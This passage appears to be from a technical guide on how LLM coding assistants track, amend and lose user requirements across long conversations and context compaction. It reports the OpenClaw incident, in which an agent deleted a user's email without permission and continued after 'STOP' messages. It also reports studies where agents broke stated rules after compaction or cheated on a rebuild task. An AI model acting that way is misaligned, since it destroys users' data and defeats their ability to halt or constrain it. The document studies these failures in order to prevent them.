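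Experiments closer to everyday use also show losses in performance. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30% when users reveal or revise what they want over several turns. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models worked on 542 programming tasks while requirements accumulated over eight turns. Depending on the model, behaviour that had been correct earlier broke in 40% to 73% of the tasks.

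When an assistant starts work may matter more than how many messages the requirements are spread across. In SpecPath, agents saw the whole history of requirements before they wrote any code. They passed 78.8% of the time when one message stated the final requirements, and 78.7% when the history repeated, split, replaced or cancelled some of them. But in 35 of 100 cases where the agent passed with the single message, it failed with at least one of the four other histories. Chance could account for much of this, because an agent with a 10% risk of failure per run would fail at least one of four runs about 34% of the time. The study covers only five tasks, but it suggests that scattered requirements do less damage if the assistant waits for all of them before starting work.

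*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to postpone its answer raised its score on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that current agents can also recover from a poor start when someone tells them what is still wrong. It gave eleven agents 72 bug-fixing tasks, with a simulated user who responded to test results after each turn. The best agent on the first turn, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 32% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra had solved 82% by the eighth. The first message was often vague, so the first-turn result doesn't show how well agents do with complete requirements.

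Engineers should ask the assistant not to start work until they have listed all the requirements they already know. They will still discover others later. When a new one affects the whole design, they can send the updated record with the request.

### Extracting requirements with a model

Keeping a record by hand interrupts the work, so users may want a model to draft it. One difficulty is that people seldom state a requirement without also saying how to meet it. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (Chakraborty and Steghöfer, 2026) analysed 359 opening prompts from developers' chats in 2023. A model classified the prompts and the researchers reviewed the results. Only two of the 290 prompts that contained a requirement gave no guidance on the solution.

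Their categories are broad, since even naming Python counts as guidance on the solution. Still, an extractor has to handle messages such as "use a queue so we don't lose uploads", where the queue may be a firm requirement or just the user's first idea for preventing losses. The extractor should record the queue and the goal of not losing uploads separately, and mark the queue as unconfirmed.

Paltenghi and Chandra built AfterVibe to recover a specification after a coding session. A model reads the conversation and the final code changes, then describes the purpose, the essential design decisions and any facts that a newcomer couldn't find in the project. It adds a checklist of required behaviours. In the regeneration test, a second agent receives only this specification and the project as it was before the change, and tries to rebuild the result.

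Across 68 sessions from a company's internal projects, code rebuilt from AfterVibe's specifications averaged 5.06 out of 6 on the scale described earlier, compared with 4.23 for code rebuilt from the developers' summaries. In one case, the developer's summary didn't distinguish failing to read a record from failing to delete it. The agent working from that summary treated the two as the same and scored 0.5, while the agent working from AfterVibe's specification scored 6.

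These scores should be read with some caution. The tests, which count for half of the points, also passed on unrelated code 51% of the time, although the checks of individual behaviours almost never did. Rewriting the weaker specifications up to three times raised the average to 5.74, but the rewriting model saw the original code and the check that had failed, and the researchers kept the best version of each specification.

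A more basic problem with using AfterVibe as a requirements record is that its regeneration test also shows only whether a specification can reproduce the code, not whether the code does what the user asked. If the import service used 400 MB and the engineer accepted it without measuring, a specification based partly on the code could leave out the 256 MB limit and still pass. An extractor for a requirements record should work from the user's messages and use the assistant's answers only to understand replies such as "yes, do that".

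### How extractors go wrong and when to confirm

An extractor can omit a requirement, merge two or invent one. Each error calls for a different check:

- **Omission:** R3 could go missing if the engineer mentioned it halfway through a message about connection settings. Nothing in the record would reveal this, so someone has to go through the user's messages and confirm that each requirement has an entry. Rebuilding the code several times may not help. In AfterVibe's tests, failed rebuilds of the same task resembled each other almost as closely as successful ones, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps in the same way.
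- **Merging:** R1 and R4 could become "log in JSON with the standard library". If the engineer later allowed third-party packages, it would be unclear whether the log format still applied. Asking whether the user could withdraw half of the entry catches this.
- **Invention:** The extractor could add "and import the remaining rows" to R2, or record a suggestion from the assistant that the engineer never answered. A program can check that every quotation in the record appears in a user message, but a person still has to decide whether the statement follows from it.

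Better instructions can reduce these errors. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, using rules such as taking details only from the user. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6%, still well below the 91% it scored with the original instructions. The rules came from examples in the same benchmark, so they may help less elsewhere.

The user doesn't need to confirm every entry immediately, and some developers in the public logs objected to agents that kept asking for confirmation. Asking immediately is worthwhile if breaking the requirement would be hard to undo, if the entry adds a number or condition that the user didn't write, or if it conflicts with another entry. The rest can wait until the assistant is about to start a large piece of work. Before a restart, the user should read the whole record, because the new conversation will contain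 no other source for correcting it.

For the import service, the assistant should ask at turn 4 whether R3 also applies to its own tests. It can record the JSON log format at turn 9 without asking and include it in the next list for the engineer to approve.

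## Changing and withdrawing requirements

A requirements record has to change whenever the user changes their mind. In the import service example, the engineer lowers the memory limit at turn 22 and withdraws the `audit_log` function at turn 26. The assistant should then keep to the new limit and leave the function out. Small models often get this wrong. In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) still wrote a withdrawn function in up to 40% of its answers, while two stronger models never did. The smaller model stopped making this mistake when it received a fresh list of the current requirements instead of the conversation.

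### Adding, amending and withdrawing

Adding a requirement creates an entry that is in force. Amending one marks the old version as replaced and puts a new version in force. Withdrawing one marks the entry as withdrawn without replacing it.

It isn't always obvious which of these a message calls for. Suppose the engineer writes at turn 27, "log this run in plain text so I can read it". This suspends R4 for one turn, and the JSON format applies again at turn 28. If the assistant records the message as a withdrawal, the JSON format won't apply again. In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) avoids this by recording the exception as a separate entry with an end point, after which the original requirement applies again.

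Repeating only some of the requirements can also cause confusion. Wu and colleagues had to revise four of the requirement histories they wrote for SpecPath because a reader could think that repeating some requirements narrowed the others. An engineer who repeats R1 and R2 at turn 20 should therefore add that the other requirements still apply.

Withdrawing a requirement can mean that the old behaviour has to stop or just that it is no longer required. "Drop `audit_log`" means removing an existing function, so code that still contains it is wrong. But if the engineer withdrew R1, they would only be allowing third-party packages, and a version that still used only the standard library would be fine. As Wu and colleagues point out, the absence of a request is not automatically a prohibition. The entry should record which kind of withdrawal applies.

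### Compiling the current set

R6 stays in the record after turn 26 so that a checker can notice if `audit_log` comes back. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, calls such an entry a tombstone. Keeping the entry also lets the engineer reinstate the requirement with its original wording and test.

The assistant doesn't need this history to do its work. It needs the current set, which a program can compile by applying the recorded changes in order. Wu and colleagues use a rule equivalent to this one:

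S(t) = (S(t − 1) \ D(t)) ∪ A(t)

Here S(t) is the set of requirements in force after turn t, D(t) contains those that the user replaces or withdraws at turn t, and A(t) contains those that come into force at turn t. After turn 18, the set for the import service contains R1 to R6. At turn 22, the user replaces "at most 512 MB" with "at most 256 MB". At turn 26, the user withdraws R6, leaving five requirements.

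The program then writes these out as a compiled specification, with the task at the top and a numbered list of the requirements in force below it. The specification doesn't mention `audit_log`. The compilation is mechanical, so most errors come from the earlier step of deciding what each message changed.

### Measuring persistence, relapse and conversation success

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, measure how well a model handles such changes. Let W(t) be the set of replaced or withdrawn requirements that count towards relapse. For the answer at turn t:

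persistence = (requirements in S(t) that the answer satisfies) / (all requirements in S(t))

relapse rate = (requirements in W(t) that the answer still carries out) / (all requirements in W(t))

A conversation succeeds only if persistence is 100% and the relapse rate is 0% at every turn. Conversation success is the share of conversations that succeed:

conversation success = (conversations that succeed) / (all conversations)

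Some withdrawn requirements don't belong in W(t), because an answer can easily satisfy them by accident. Suppose a user bans the word "very" and later lifts the ban. About 94% of the model's ordinary answers don't contain the word, so its absence doesn't show that the model is still following the ban. Varshney and Yadav measured how often answers met each rule when nobody had asked for it, and counted only rules with a rate of 10% or less, such as a ban on commas, which fewer than 5% of ordinary answers meet. They also left out a replaced requirement if any answer that met the new version would also meet the old one.

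Suppose the version of the import service that peaks at 400 MB but meets R1 to R4 still contains `audit_log`. Its persistence is 4/5, or 80%, as before. The old memory limit doesn't count towards relapse, because any service that stays within 256 MB also stays within 512 MB. R6 does count, because code rarely contains a function called `audit_log` unless someone asked for it, so the relapse rate is 1/1, or 100%. The conversation fails however good the other 29 answers were, so conversation success is 0/1, or 0%.

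Yang's method counts a relapse when an answer meets the old version of a requirement but not the new one, so it would also count the 400 MB peak, which meets only the old memory limit. If the assistant had removed `audit_log` but still used 400 MB, the relapse rate would be 0% under the first method and 50% under Yang's. Relapse rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

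### ReBIND: withdrawn functions in generated code

Zhu built ReBIND, a system that records requirements and compiles the current set, and tested it on 67 short Python exercises. Each exercise has three checkers. One runs tests, one looks for the required function, and one confirms that the code uses only the standard library. All 201 checkers accepted a correct solution and rejected deliberately faulty ones.

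In each conversation, the user sets the exercise and then asks for two, five or eight extra helper functions, which can be empty. The user later cancels the second function and tells the model not to define it. In some conversations, unrelated requests, such as noting the running time, come before the cancellation. The model then writes the code once. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B still defined the cancelled function.

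| Helper functions requested | Cancelled immediately | Cancelled after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Relapse rose steeply with the number of requests, but adding up to eight more turns after the cancellation had no detectable effect. The helper functions were similar, though, so the model may partly have confused them. This would happen less with requirements as different as a memory limit and a log format.

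Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never defined the cancelled function in about 600 answers each, so their true relapse rate on these tasks is probably at most about 0.5%.

Some of Qwen3-8B's answers still included the cancelled function, next to a comment that it had been removed. A human reviewer missed four such functions that the checker had found, so reading the comments can't replace searching the code.

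Zhu then compared three remedies, each with a limit of three attempts and 4,000 tokens per conversation:

| Remedy | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| Blind retry: the model tries again if a checker fails, but no checker knows what the user withdrew | 25.0% |
| Retry with the record: the model also receives a report of any relapse | 2.5% |
| Compiled specification: the model receives the current set instead of the conversation | 0.0% |

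Most of the improvement came from being able to detect relapse at all, which is the best evidence for marking withdrawn entries instead of deleting them. The result for the compiled specification is less surprising, because the specification never mentions the cancelled function and the model would have had to invent one with the same name. The record was also correct from the start because the conversations followed a script. If a model had drafted the record from a real chat and missed the withdrawal, the specification would have listed the function as a requirement.

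Compilation also had drawbacks. In a separate comparison, 6.0% of the answers written from a compiled specification were not valid Python, compared with 0.2% of those written from the conversation, and the average score fell by 3.4 points. Even if every invalid answer counted as a relapse, compilation would still lead to fewer relapses.

The scripts contain only the user's messages, so the model never saw its own earlier code with the cancelled function in it. In the import service, `audit_log` has been in the code since turn 18, and other functions may call it by turn 26. ReBIND's results don't show how much harder this makes withdrawing a requirement.

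### StateWise: a model that tracks the rules and breaks them

Varshney and Yadav included the model's earlier answers in conversations of four to eight turns. The user adds, amends and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase, and at most three apply at once. In half of the conversations, the user also makes an unrelated request and then returns to the task.

Llama-3.1-8B's persistence fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth. Its relapse rate stayed between 9% and 13%. As in SEQUOR, the model's own mistakes remained in the conversation, which may have contributed to the decline in persistence. The number of rules in force could also grow from one or two at the start to three.

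An obvious remedy is to have the model write down the current and withdrawn rules before each answer. Without training, this made things worse:

| | Persistence | Relapse rate | Conversation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 79.3% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| Model keeps its own record | 58.7% | 16.2% | 8.8% |

The model's record was exactly right in only 0.3% of turns. It left out rules, invented others from the task's content, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. Because the record had to match the correct one exactly and in a set format, the 0.3% probably understates how well the model tracked the rules. But its answers also got worse, and that finding doesn't depend on the record's format.

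Varshney and Yadav then trained the model in two stages, first to list the rules and answer from such a list, and then on its own answers that had passed every check. After this training, its record of the rules was exactly right at 92% of turns for the kinds of rule used in training. Yet its relapse rate in the same conversations rose from 11.0% to 25.8%. Learning to follow rules more reliably seems to have also made it more likely to follow withdrawn ones. Like the models in Kruthof's experiment, it could state the requirements correctly and still break them.

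The third stage used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The model itself wrote both answers in each of the 931 pairs. In about 70% of the pairs, the worse answer followed a withdrawn rule and the better one passed every check. The other pairs concerned rules in force.

| | Original model | After two stages | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
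| Relapse, familiar kinds of rule | 11.0% | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Relapse, including unfamiliar kinds | 13.0% | 24.6% | 9.4% |
| Conversation success, familiar kinds of rule | 27.5% | 35.0% | 55.4% |
| Conversation success, including unfamiliar kinds | 29.0% | 32.7% | 37.0% |

The method needed the pairs about withdrawn rules. When all the pairs instead concerned rules still in force, relapse rose to 28.4% on the set that included unfamiliar rules. The full method also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where relapse fell from 23.0% in the original model to 14.4%. In a second run on Llama, relapse was again much lower than in the two-stage model, but the drop from the original model's 12.4% to 9.7% could have been due to chance.

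The trained model got worse at other kinds of instruction following. Its score on IFEval, a single-message test, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. On Multi-IF, where requirements accumulate and the user never withdraws any, its third-turn score fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained model's parameters with the original's recovered most of these losses, but the relapse rate went back up to 15.2%.

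Yang trained larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to list the current rules before answering, and penalised them for relapse. Over the first 30 turns of SEQUOR, the untrained models lost 16 to 33 percentage points of accuracy, while the trained ones lost about 3. This is strong evidence that training can improve persistence, but SEQUOR doesn't measure relapse.

### Does it help to mention a withdrawn requirement?

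The two studies seem to give opposite advice on this. When Zhu added a one-sentence reminder that the requirement to define the function "has been revoked", relapse fell from 13.5% to 8.7%. An irrelevant note of similar length had no detectable effect (14.0%). Relapse fell furthest, to 4.7%, with a note saying that the function was no longer needed and that the model should define only the task function and the helper functions still required.

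Varshney and Yadav instead put a list of the rules in force before every user message, followed by the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. Relapse rose from 13.0% to 38.0%. It was 14.8% when the list contained only the rules in force, so nearly all of the increase came from adding the withdrawn rules.

| | Reminder in ReBIND | List in StateWise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | one sentence about the withdrawal | rules under a "do not follow" heading |
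| Number of items | one | every withdrawn or replaced rule |
| Placement | once, before the only answer | before every user message |
| Earlier answers in view | none | all, including some that had followed the withdrawn rules |
| Task | leave out a Python function | stop following a formatting rule |
| Model | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |

Varshney and Yadav suggest that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule prompts a small model to follow it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reminder in ReBIND also named the function.

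Other research suggests that naming something to forbid it can backfire but usually doesn't. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B questions with an obvious one-word answer and banned that word. In 27% of the cases where the model used the word anyway, the ban had made the word more likely than it was without one. In the rest, the ban didn't make it unlikely enough. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models explicitly mentioned a concept in 10% of texts when the prompt didn't bring it up, and in none when they were told to avoid it.

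The number of items and the repetition are more plausible causes. The list repeated several rules at every turn, and the model had to account for a heading that reversed their meaning. A withdrawn ban became a double negative, such as "do not follow: use no commas". By contrast, the reminder in ReBIND was one plain sentence about one function. Neither study varied these features separately, so this explanation is still a guess.

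The studies also differ on whether a list of the requirements in force prevents relapse. In ReBIND, such a list eliminated relapse. In StateWise, a similar list had no clear effect on relapse, although persistence rose from 79.9% to 87.7%. This is probably because ReBIND's list replaced the conversation, while StateWise's was added to it, so the model could still copy the old requests and the answers that had followed them.

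The safest way to withdraw a requirement is to announce it once, in a plain sentence that also describes what the result should now look like. After that, the user should leave the requirement out of any list they send to the model but keep it in the record for checking. If a small model starts following the withdrawn requirement again, opening a new conversation with the compiled specification works better than more reminders.

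### Evidence from larger and newer models

ReBIND and StateWise showed relapse only in models with seven or eight billion parameters, and StateWise measured the fall in persistence in one of them. The strongest current models probably relapse far less on tasks this simple.

AI assistants handle simple amendments well. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, GPT-5.5 scored 99% on arithmetic problems stated in one message and 97% when the user changed two details during the conversation. The score fell to 84.5% when the user also switched to a related task twice. On database queries with task switches, repeating the complete current request at every turn raised the score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% scored when the request was given in a single message.

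Recent models can still make mistakes when requirements have a more complicated history. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks. In some conversations, the user proposed a change and then accepted or rejected it. Average accuracy was 5.6 points lower after an accepted change than in the same conversation without a proposal. It was 8.1 points lower after a rejected change, even though rejecting a change leaves the task as it was.

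Much of this loss did not come from changing requirements, since two neutral clarifying questions alone caused a 4.4-point loss. But 60% of the new errors after a rejected proposal contained the rejected content, and 31% of those after an accepted change contained the old requirement. Chen and colleagues also found that the revised tasks were about as easy as the originals when stated directly in one message (91% and 92% correct). This is another reason to send the current version of a requirement and leave out how the user arrived at it.

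Users should also state a change explicitly rather than expect the assistant to infer it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and a Gemini 4 model on conversations in which a life event had changed the user's preferences, but the user had never said so. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. Having the models take notes first lowered accuracy from 27% to 21.5% and from 58% to 42%, respectively. Implied preferences like these are harder to record than explicit requirements, but the results show that even the newest models can take notes that make their answers worse.

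### Changing R5 and R6

At turn 22, the engineer could write, "The memory limit is now 256 MB instead of 512 MB. Everything else still applies." If the engineer only wants to know whether 128 MB is feasible, it's better to ask in a separate chat, so that a rejected figure doesn't stay in the main conversation.

At turn 26, the engineer could write, "Remove `audit_log` and every call to it. Keep only the helper functions that the current requirements need." If the function reappears later, the engineer should delete it and start a new conversation with the cleaned code and the five requirements in force. In the old conversation, the model would still have the earlier code as an example to copy.

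After either change, the engineer should check all five requirements and search for `audit_log`, even if the latest request seems to have worked. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that in 20.9% of cases where an agent repaired one requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. For example, the assistant could reduce memory use with a third-party package that breaks R1.

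## Keeping requirements in view when the history is shortened

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

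This explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. Other causes are possible. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. Her screenshot also shows the agent continuing after messages such as "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". Losing an old instruction can't explain why the agent ignored new ones, although the harness may not have passed them to the model in time. Reports also differ on how much the agent deleted. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central put the loss at hundreds of emails.

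An experiment modelled on the incident shows that Yue's explanation is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox, tools for reading and deleting email, and an instruction not to act until told. The agent used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and the same summarising prompt as OpenClaw. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 sessions after compaction and a neutral message such as "continue". The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%). It deleted email in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included the instruction (8%).

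### Where a requirement drops out

Compaction usually works like this:

1. The harness compares the length of the conversation with a limit. This is typically 90% to 95% of the context window, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).
2. The harness asks a model to summarise the work so far. Anthropic's default prompt asks for the current state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention requirements. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.
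3. The model writes the summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token conversations were only about 350 to 860 tokens long, so most details had to go.
4. The harness discards the old messages and continues from the summary, plus anything it keeps or reloads. The agents in *RECAP* (2026), for example, keep the original task prompt and their latest action with its result. A requirement in that prompt survives word for word, but one from turn 4 depends on the summary.
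5. When the conversation fills up again, the model summarises the old summary along with the newer messages, so a requirement that the first summary left out usually stays lost.

Suppose the harness compacts the import service conversation just before turn 30. The summary records that the service rejects rows without a timestamp, logs in JSON and must stay under 256 MB, and that the next step is to speed up large imports. It describes the work well but omits R1 and R3. The assistant can see from the code that the service uses only standard modules, but not that the engineer insists on it. The connection settings may show which database the service uses, but not that the assistant must never write to the production one.

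### How often agents then break the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect of ordinary compaction on seven models. Each test conversation starts with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then does unrelated work, the harness compacts the history, and the user asks for something that would break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's final action breaks the rule, for example by looking for an outside email address.

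With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models did so in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when nobody had stated a rule. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Each overall percentage is based on 189 runs, because the experiment's 1,323 episodes were split across seven conditions.

Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but they broke it 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. These figures also include runs with extra material in the history, but a recheck of 81 compaction episodes gave almost the same result (0% and 40%). In another test, Chen edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back.

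Chen then had one model write the summary and another continue the work. The table shows how often the agent broke a rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as agent | GLM-5.1 as agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The summarising model clearly influences the outcome more than the agent does, since every agent did well with GLM's summaries. But the agent also matters, contrary to Chen's conclusion that the summarising model, not the agent, determines the outcome. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude. An engineer who lets a cheaper model write the summaries should therefore test that model, even if the main one is reliable.

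Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit or a required language. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's personal data, which models tend to follow without being told. R3 probably falls in between. Many models would hesitate to delete a production table, but loading rows into one looks like normal work for an import service.

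As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The main experiment also used a tight word limit, so its 30% violation rate isn't an estimate for everyday use. The rate can also be higher. Agents broke the rule 65% to 95% of the time in tests of 20 runs each with the summarising components of two existing agent frameworks, LangGraph and LangMem.

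### Which requirements summaries lose

Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the public dataset described earlier, and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of these constraints as scored by one LLM judge, and 75.5% as scored by a second judge from another model family.

Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements that described features, but 36% of instructions about how the agent should work and 37% of those about what it should leave alone. At these rates, R4, the JSON log format, is fairly safe, but R3 has roughly a one in three chance of being lost at each compaction.

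Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs a prohibition only to continue correctly. An agent can also recover some information about features by reading the code, but the code doesn't record a prohibition that the user stated only in conversation.

Repeated compaction makes the problem worse. In another experiment, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, even though the summarising prompt called for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. In these runs, agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain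 why they started.

A good result on the task doesn't show that the requirements survived. Salle and colleagues found that compacting the history more often had no measurable effect on task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The import service could pass all its feature tests even after the assistant had lost R3.

Wang and colleagues report much heavier losses than the 19% in real sessions. In their main tests, summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17% of the constraints. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing; the methods that do averaged about 23%. Many of the models were small, and some conversations were made by joining over 100 separate chats on similar topics, with a single instruction at the start. The 19% figure is a better guide to coding work, although it comes from only 44 sessions.

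These tests are more useful for comparing ways to state a requirement. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of the constraints stated at the start of a tool-using conversation, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end. Calling a constraint important raised the share kept from 24% to 38%. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, and doing both did not raise it further. Repeating the constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at around 30.

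Telling the summarising model to preserve every constraint also helped, but most constraints were still lost. On the joined chats, the survival rate rose from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. None of these studies tested the strongest public models of late 2026, which may write better summaries.

### Pinning requirements

Pinning means exempting chosen text from compaction and reinserting it word for word afterwards. In Chen's tests, the pinned rule took up about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. Pinning also worked when the rule was one of 16 in the list.

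Pinning could make an agent overcautious, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of these with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the full history. The pinned version may have made it clearer which actions the rule covered.

Someone still has to decide which requirements to pin. Chen's method needs a rule that can be quoted, so it can't protect a requirement the user only implied. Wang and colleagues automated the selection with a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the harness appends to the summary. On average, 93% of the constraints reached the list, and agents given the list complied 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% when they had only the summary. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token conversation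 took at most 13 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

The small model only adds entries and skips duplicates, so if the engineer in the import service example lowers the memory limit, the list could contain both 512 MB and 256 MB. The list might also keep R6 after the engineer withdraws that requirement. An outdated pin can be worse than a missing one because the harness reinserts it after every compaction. The harness should pin only the current set compiled from the requirements record, and the engineer should update the record before the next compaction.

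Saving the full conversation to a file is not a substitute for pinning. Salle and colleagues tried this and gave the agent the file's location in the summary. Task scores stayed about the same for two models and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex on a research replication benchmark. They didn't measure whether the file helped agents keep following the rules, but an agent that has lost a rule has little reason to search the file for it.

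### Where to keep a requirement

Few users can change how their harness compacts a conversation, but many can choose where to write a requirement. Chen put the same rules in different places before compaction. Violations didn't rise when a rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer supplies and the harness preserves. They rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in tool output.

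Keeping a requirement in view depends on whether the harness retains or reloads its text, and products handle this differently. Chen's memory entries were part of the history that the model summarised, whereas Claude Code reloads its automatic memory from disk.

The table combines Anthropic's May 2026 documentation for Claude Code with results from *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026). *Harness-IF* tested which instruction models follow when two places contain conflicting ones. A lower rank number means that models followed the instructions in that place more often. A skill is a reusable set of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task.

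| Where the requirement is | After compaction in Claude Code | Average rank in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| User message | only what the summary keeps | 2.2 |
| System prompt | unchanged | 2.2 |
| Main project instruction file | reloaded from disk | 2.2 |
| Instruction file in a subfolder, or rule tied to certain files | absent until the agent opens a matching file | not tested |
| Automatic memory | reloaded from disk | not tested |
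| Tool description | reloaded | 3.8 |
| Skill | reloaded if the agent has used it, but long ones lose their later parts | 4.6 |

The ranks come from 916 runs with nine older models and four pairs of conflicting style rules. Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order. The test suggests that moving a requirement from a user message to a project file does not lower its priority, but moving it to a tool or skill description may.

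Huang and colleagues also measured how often 12 newer models followed rules that didn't conflict with any other rule. Compliance was 83% for rules in tool descriptions, 79% in project files, 79% in skills, 74% in system prompts and 55% in user messages. The low figure for user messages may reflect the rules rather than the place, because each place contained different rules, and every scored rule in a user message went against the models' default behaviour. Compliance with such rules averaged only about 72% across all places. An LLM judge was also involved in 87% of the verdicts, and another model that rejudged a sample of them agreed only 62% of the time.

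The main instruction file is usually the best place for a requirement that should last through a coding project. An instruction file is a project file of standing rules, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding assistant loads. Anthropic says Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction and puts it back into the session.

Craft contradicts this in *CLAUDE.md Compaction*, claiming that Claude Code summarises the file during long sessions and drops rules that haven't come up recently. The post also advertises a $27 pack of rules designed to survive this. According to Anthropic, an instruction disappears only if it was given solely in conversation, or is in a subfolder's file or a file-specific rule that hasn't reloaded yet. Craft's advice to make rules "file-scoped where possible" could therefore backfire. A user who ties R3 to the database folder would lose it at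 compaction until the agent next opened a file there.

By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if there is also a CLAUDE.md, so a requirement written only in AGENTS.md may never reach the model. When a user asks it to "remember" something, Claude Code saves that to automatic memory rather than to either file. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the memory index at the start of a conversation, whichever comes first, and the agent has to open the more detailed notes itself. Users can check what has loaded with the `/context` command.

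Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files take up context and reduce adherence. This is a vendor's advice rather than an experimental threshold, but the import service's five requirements would fit in five lines. When the memory limit changes at turn 22, the engineer has to update the file, or it will reintroduce the old limit of 512 MB. The model may not see the edit until the file next reloads, so the engineer should also state the change in the conversation.

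### Restating requirements and starting again

If there is no suitable file and the harness doesn't support pinning, the user can restate the requirements. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, a large improvement but not a reliable safeguard. Some of the summaries had turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete email, so the restriction conflicted with the agent's apparent task. The user should therefore correct the task as well, by saying "You are only making suggestions. Don't delete anything until I approve it."

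Restating the requirements at every turn makes the model process many extra tokens, because each copy stays in the history. Suppose the five requirements take 100 tokens and the harness calls the model once per turn. If the engineer repeats them in all 30 messages, the model processes 46,500 extra tokens (100 × (1 + 2 + … + 30)). A single pinned copy adds 3,000 (100 × 30). Both totals grow when an agent calls the model many times per turn. People also get tired of pasting the same list, and may paste an old version.

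It makes more sense to restate the list just after compaction, when the model has only the summary, and just before a large or risky piece of work, since SEQUOR's results suggest that the benefit of a restatement can fade within ten turns. In Claude Code, the user can start compaction and specify what the summary should focus on, for example with `/compact keep every requirement word for word`. This makes the summary more likely to include the requirements, but the user should still check them against the record.

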